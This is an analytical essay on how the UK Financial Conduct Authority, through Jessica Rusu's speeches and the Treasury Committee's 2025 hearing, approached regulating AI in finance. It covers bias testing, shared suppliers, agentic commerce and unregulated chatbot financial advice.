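In an April 2023 speech to a fintech conference, Rusu called ChatGPT "game-changing" but gave the risks of AI a single sentence, naming data bias, model risk and the monitoring of outcomes. By 5 October, in *AI: Flipping the coin in financial services* (2023), she said that a focus on AI alone was too narrow. She compared AI to a coin spinning in the air, with benefits on one side and risks on the other, and said that people could still influence how it landed. She discussed four areas that would affect the result: digital infrastructure, resilience, consumer safety and data. One of the speech's headline claims was that beneficial innovations from AI "will only materialise via regulation". This is too strong, since her examples show that AI can be useful in finance but not that it needs regulation to be useful.

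Rusu was concerned that many financial firms depend on the same few technology companies for infrastructure. A bank can check its own cloud supplier, but it has little control over whether its competitors use the same one. If that supplier fails, they may all lose services at once. The regulators responded with a regime for critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. The Treasury would designate these suppliers, and the regulators would set requirements for the services they provide to financial firms. In April 2024, while the rules were still proposals, the FCA said the regime could also cover an AI model that many firms share. If several lenders use the same faulty scoring model, a borrower wrongly refused by one will probably be refused by the others.

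The 2022 survey gives some support to this concern because two cloud providers accounted for 75% of the firms that used cloud services. Rusu also said that most AI ran on the cloud, but only 18% of machine-learning applications in the survey did. The share was 74% at insurers and 8% at banks. Large language models may have raised the overall share in the following year, because firms often use them through the cloud, but she gave no newer figure.

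The FCA's resilience rules require many firms to keep disruption to their important services within set limits, even in severe but plausible conditions. A bank that relies on an AI model to check payments for fraud therefore needs another way to handle payments if the model goes down.

On consumer safety, Rusu described a phone call in which a criminal uses AI to fake a child's voice and ask the child's parent for money. The Senior Managers Regime can hold banks' senior managers accountable for how well their firms protect customers from such fraud, but it doesn't apply to the criminal, who doesn't work for a regulated firm.

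Rusu repeated that AI depends on good records and clear ownership of them, and asked whether a firm should process someone's data just because it can. Insurance shows the difficulty. Suppose that, of 100 customers, 80 will each cost an insurer £150 a year and 20 will each cost £900. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone £300 to break even. With a perfectly accurate model, it can charge the 80 half as much and the other 20 three times as much, and some of the 20 will go without insurance. Rusu hoped that language models would help people who were shut out of insurance by tailoring products to them, but tailoring can also shut people out. The FCA acknowledged this in 2024, when it said that firms whose AI amplifies bias against some groups might be breaking the Consumer Duty unless they could objectively justify the different outcomes. An insurer would presumably argue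 that higher costs are such a justification.

### What changed in 2024

In her foreword to the *AI Update*, Rusu wrote that firms might need to change how they manage risk because of the speed, scale and complexity of AI, and that "regulation will have to adapt as well". She expected more attention to testing, validation and explainability. The foreword goes a little further than her November 2022 speech, though she gave no example of a rule the FCA would change. The FCA and the Bank had asked in their discussion paper whether each firm should have a senior manager dedicated to AI. Respondents said existing structures were enough. The firms among them had an interest in saying so, because they would have had to fill the new post.

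By October 2024 Rusu was talking more about helping firms to adopt AI. The FCA had gained a secondary objective to support the UK's growth and international competitiveness. In *Ten years of FCA innovation* (2024), she spoke of "removing blockers to innovation" and described the regulator as a bridge rather than a wall. She said that AI projects made up almost half of all applications to the Digital Sandbox, the forerunner of the Supercharged Sandbox, since it had become permanent in August 2023. There were 53 such applications, so demand was growing from a small base.

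In the same speech, Rusu announced the AI Lab and said its policy sprint would include consumer representatives, whom she had not mentioned in her account of the CryptoSprint. She also asked for views on how the FCA's existing framework was working for AI and how it might need to change.

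## The case against new AI rules and the challenge from Parliament, 2025 to 2026

By the summer of 2025, Rusu was arguing that the FCA's framework needed no new rules for AI. She set out the argument at City Week, a finance conference, on 1 July 2025:

1. Existing rules, such as the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, already give the FCA oversight of AI in financial services.
2. AI changes faster than the FCA can write rules for it.
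3. Without AI rules to amend, the FCA can respond quickly to changes in technology and markets, which gives the UK a competitive advantage.
4. So the FCA doesn't need new rules for AI.

The second step is a good argument against detailed rules. A rule on how to document decision trees would be useless for a language model. But a rule that lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons would apply to both, and would not go out of date when lenders changed their models. The Consumer Duty is a general rule of this kind. The speed at which AI changes is therefore a reason to write general rules rather than none.

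The third step does not account for the harm uncertainty does to firms, which they had already complained about in the 2022 survey. Rusu reported in the same speech that the FCA had received 70 responses to its paper on AI Live Testing, and that some respondents thought ambiguous governance frameworks might stop firms from innovating. She replied that the existing frameworks were enough and invited worried firms to talk to the FCA, but that invitation helps only the firms that get a conversation.

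### The hearing of 15 October 2025

The Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, questioned Rusu on this position alongside three other witnesses. The other witnesses were David Geale, who ran payments and digital finance at the FCA, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England, and Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system.

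According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Meg Hillier asked how regulators that call themselves "technology agnostic" could show that they understood the extra risks of AI. Rusu said the principle meant not telling firms which supplier or technique to use, and that the FCA intended to be "increasingly tech positive". The FCA can favour technology in general without favouring a product, but Rusu's answer did not directly address Hillier's question about competence. Hall answered more directly, saying that being agnostic did not mean being blind to technology and that the Bank could change its approach if AI produced a specific reason to. Geale thought that AI mostly worsens existing risks, such as dependence on outside suppliers, and that the FCA has tools for those.

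Rusu said a little later that no two models have exactly the same parameters, so a tester judges a model by looking at the data going in and the results coming out, and checking whether the effect is what the firm expected. Geale said FCA supervisors are not coders and would not examine the model itself. When Hillier asked about a rogue piece of data, Geale said he did not think the FCA could spot one, but that it would look for bad outcomes and expect the firm to trace the cause.

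That is a realistic way to supervise 50,000 firms, but it depends on the firms understanding their own models. Mutton said that only 34% of managers in the regulators' survey felt they fully understood them. Geale said that "I did not understand it" is no defence, and that the FCA had taken action against a high-cost lender that didn't understand its algorithm. He knew of no case where the FCA had intervened specifically over how a firm managed AI.

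Chris Coghlan, one of the MPs, told the witnesses he had a sense of déjà vu, having audited mortgage-debt models at an investment bank in 2007 without understanding them. Hall replied that those models had relied on the assumption that mortgages in different places wouldn't default together, and that some firms hadn't realised how much depended on it. Checking inputs and outputs in 2006 would probably not have exposed the problem, because the conditions that broke the models hadn't occurred yet. Hall suggested adversarial tests, in which one AI system searches for situations where another fails.

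The approach also depends on the FCA learning of harm. Rusu listed complaints, social media and the FCA's contact centre among its sources. These should reveal a chatbot that gives absurd answers, but are less likely to reveal a lender that charges women one percentage point more than similar men, because the women don't see the men's rates and so have no reason to complain.

### Ten chief executives

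Rusu gave one example of controlling for bias, in which a data scientist has performance records for ten chief executives, nine men and one woman, and wants to predict the performance of a future group with a different mix. She said the data scientist can make the model's future use "non-biased" by adding synthetic data to the training set.

A computer typically fits a model by reducing its average error over the training records. If the model gets all nine men right and misses the one woman's rating by 4 points, the average error is only 0.4, so improving the prediction for her lowers it only slightly. If eight synthetic records of women were added and the model missed each woman's rating by 4 points, the average error would be 2, and mistakes about women would count as much as mistakes about men.

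But somebody has to decide what the synthetic women are like. Suppose the men's ratings average 6 out of 10 and the woman's is 4.

| Training data | Men's average | Women's average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ten real records | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Plus eight synthetic women modelled on the real woman | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Plus eight average men's records, relabelled as women's | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

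Modelling the new records on the real woman doesn't change the gap, and it makes one person's result look like the results of nine. Relabelling men's records nearly closes the gap, but only because the data scientist has assumed that women perform as men do. That assumption is a better starting point than relying on one person, but the data haven't confirmed it.

Neither method checks whether the ratings were fair. Suppose the woman did as well as the men but her board marked her down by two points. The first method turns that one unfair rating into nine. The second dilutes the unfair rating but may leave other unfairness in place. If boards also mark down anyone who has taken a career break, the relabelled records keep that penalty, which will fall mostly on women if they take more breaks. A tester who compared the model's predictions with the boards' ratings would find a good match, because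 both contain the same prejudice. Detecting that prejudice would require another measure of performance, such as company results, which depend on a lot besides the chief executive.

So Rusu's technique can correct an unbalanced sample, but "non-biased" overstates what it can do. She was answering an MP on the spot, and in 2022 she had said that bias can come from developers' choices as well as from the sample.

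The Treasury Committee had heard from three academics on 24 June, a week before the City Week speech. Galina Andreeva, who directs the Credit Research Centre at the University of Edinburgh, largely supported the FCA's premise. She thought generative AI amplified old risks but saw "nothing fundamentally different". Sandra Wachter of Oxford agreed that bias and poor explainability affect both older predictive models and generative ones, but said bias takes a different form in generative AI and firms need different ways to detect it. She also thought hallucination, where a model states something false, might be a new risk.

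Wachter's point limits how widely the chief executive example applies. The model in that example produces a number from a table, whereas a savings chatbot responds to a conversation. The chatbot might suggest shares to men and cash accounts to women on the same income, and adding eight rows to a table wouldn't fix that. The firm could still test inputs and outputs by sending identical questions under male and female names, but it would have to decide which of the many differences in wording between the answers matter.

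### Credit, growth and the possibility of regulation

Rusu, who used to work in credit, used it as her example of where the FCA was right not to write a rule. She said regulators might have barred AI from credit decisions, but the FCA had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers who did better with it. She was probably thinking of the European Union's AI Act, which treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. However, the Act allows AI in credit scoring under conditions such as human oversight, rather than imposing the ban she described. The European Commission's proposal to delay those conditions, made a month after the hearing, is better support for her position.

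John Glen asked about customers lenders would rather avoid, since AI can infer more about who they are. Rusu replied that someone from a high-crime postcode can now use other data to show a well-paid job and good financial behaviour. She accepted that more data could also exclude some people, but concluded that the more a firm knows, the better it will be at offering credit or insurance. More data does improve a firm's predictions, but the customers it identifies as costly would still pay more.

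Glen then asked for published data that would show whether vulnerable groups were gaining or losing. Geale cited a research note on insurance that found no evidence of systemic bias, and said the FCA would look at AI in insurers' pricing in 2026. Rusu mentioned a recent FCA article on bias in mortgages. Separate studies like these are useful, but the FCA would have to repeat the same measurements to show the trend Glen asked about. Geale said that if whole communities lost access, that would be a question of social policy, because the FCA can't force lenders to lend.

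Hillier also asked whether the government's drive for growth was pushing regulators towards a light touch. In a speech the month before, *Regulating for growth*, Rusu had described innovation and technology as central to the FCA's strategy for growth (Rusu, 2025). She told Hillier that the FCA was balanced and that its aims on crime, consumers and markets reinforced each other, then described the record demand for its testing services. That demand shows that firms like the services, but growth and protection could still easily conflict. For example, six more months of testing for a mortgage chatbot would protect borrowers but delay the launch. Hall acknowledged that trade-off and said firms should adopt high-stakes uses more slowly.

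Hillier quoted Rusu's July speech to her and asked whether she could foresee any need for Parliament to set limits. Rusu said she "would not forecast" that the FCA would never need regulation. This was more moderate than her rhetorical question in July, "how could we possibly write rules" that keep up with AI, but she gave no test for when rules would be needed. Hall did say that his committee could recommend new powers if risk built up in major institutions, important markets or services such as payments.

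### The committee's verdict

In January 2026 the committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach and said they were "not doing enough", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It concluded that they were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. "Wait-and-see" is a little harsh on the FCA, which had started two testing services the previous year, but those services reach only the firms that take part, and the committee was concerned with everyone else.

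The MPs' main recommendation to the FCA was to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They wanted the guidance to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they answer for. They also asked the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests based on AI scenarios, which Hall had told them was possible.

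The regulators still declined to write AI-specific rules. But according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, they accepted that firms needed more clarity about how existing rules apply, especially to generative models. The FCA committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice. In effect, it had accepted the complaint that Rusu reported in July 2025, when she responded that the frameworks were enough.

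### Agentic commerce

Rusu repeated the promise of "no new rules" on 21 April 2026, in a speech at UK FinTech Week that was mainly about agentic commerce, in which people set their preferences, permissions and limits and an AI system then buys things for them. She compared it to the arrival of online shopping 25 years earlier, and said AI's challenge to accountability, trust and control called for "a fundamentally new approach". She didn't explain how this approach would fit with unchanged rules, though it could if she meant new technical standards and agreements between companies.

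Suppose a customer tells an agent to renew her car insurance for less than £500. Her current insurer offers £490, with an excess (the part of a claim she pays herself) of £250. The agent instead buys a policy for £460 with an excess of £750. After an accident she is £470 worse off.

Rusu said consumer consent "remains central", but it is unclear what this customer consented to. She agreed to the price limit but never saw the policy. UK payment law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, but the bank could argue that she authorised this one when she gave the agent its instructions. She could complain under the Consumer Duty that the agent ignored the excess if it belonged to a regulated broker, but she might not be able to if it belonged to a technology company outside the FCA's remit.

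By October Rusu was proposing a framework for these questions. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA would work on it with industry, other regulators and leading AI labs. The framework would cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has delegated, who is accountable and how the agent carries out a transaction. The FCA gave no deadline. In an FCA-commissioned survey that April, 20% of 5,026 consumers said they would probably or definitely use an agent that could act within limits they had set.

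On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA warned firms to communicate transparently, according to *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The expectations are not rules, but they are specific to one kind of AI, which makes the FCA's approach less technology-neutral than it was in 2025.

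### When a chatbot gives financial advice

Rusu's speech at Bloomberg on 19 October 2026 addressed a gap in the first step of her 2025 argument. Existing rules let the FCA oversee AI at the firms it regulates, but many people now take their questions about money to companies it doesn't regulate.

According to EconoTimes, the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. Consumers' protection therefore depends on what a company built its tool for, even if the advice and the loss are identical, which is in tension with the FCA's preference for judging by outcomes. For example, if a financial adviser gave a 30-year-old unsuitable advice to move her pension into a particular fund, she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and might receive compensation. She has no such protection if she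 types her salary, savings and pension into a general-purpose chatbot and it recommends the same fund.

Rusu said AI could widen access to financial information but also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). She called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". She said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026).

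Her figures came from two surveys, which some press reports confused. In July the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help, and 44% of the young adults wrongly believed that someone regulates AI-generated financial information. In the April consumer survey, only 40% of people correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse when a general-purpose AI tool gives investment advice. Grice reports that 40% of young investors think the FCA regulates chatbots, which seems to mix the two findings. With a sample of 666, the 44% could be off by about four points by chance, but the misunderstanding is plainly common.

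Other results from the July survey, reported in International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, help show what a disclaimer could achieve. 73% of respondents already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on what it told them. Another warning about accuracy might therefore change little. But 32% thought they would get compensation if AI advice went wrong, and a plain statement that they wouldn't could correct that. The statement still wouldn't compensate anyone, and the FCA can only ask AI providers to include it because they are outside its remit.

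Parliament and the Treasury decide how far that remit extends, so the FCA could not expand it alone, though it could ask them to. Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

The FCA may still change the boundary. The Mills Review, its study of AI in retail finance, made seven recommendations in July 2026, and Rusu said six were already part of the FCA's work. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review the boundary within three to six months (between October 2026 and January 2027). The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are.

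### The October examples and what MPs had asked for

On the day of Rusu's speech, the FCA also published the examples it had promised in *AI in financial services* (2026), more than two months before the committee's deadline. The publication draws on the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab, and covers the subjects MPs had named. Separate parts cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples include testing results across groups of customers and assigning responsibility for AI. They also warn of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

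In her speech, Rusu described examples of poor practice: tools with no defined need, tools that exclude vulnerable customers, and tools whose makers overstate what the tools can do. A firm could quickly check a project against these warnings.

MPs had asked for comprehensive guidance, however, and examples are a weaker form of guidance. Suppose a lender follows the advice to test across groups and finds that its model refuses 12% of applicants under 30 and 9% of similar applicants over 30. The example supports the decision to test, but the lender also needs to know whether a three-percentage-point gap is acceptable. A senior manager needs to know how much testing would count as reasonable steps if the FCA later decides that the gap is unacceptable.

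The examples add no new requirements, but firms would be unwise to treat them as optional. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* also expect enforcement, and say the FCA has found failings at more than 200 companies. The FCA normally has to consult and publish a cost-benefit analysis before it makes a rule. Publishing examples lets it move faster, as Rusu wanted, but gives firms less chance to object to standards that supervisors may apply to them.

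How urgent this is depends on what firms use AI for. In 2025 Rusu said that most used it internally, and Mutton said that about 70% of uses were low-impact. Both regulators were reassured by firms' caution. They planned to publish a new joint survey in the week of 26 October 2026. The figure to compare is the share of AI systems that now make or shape decisions about customers.
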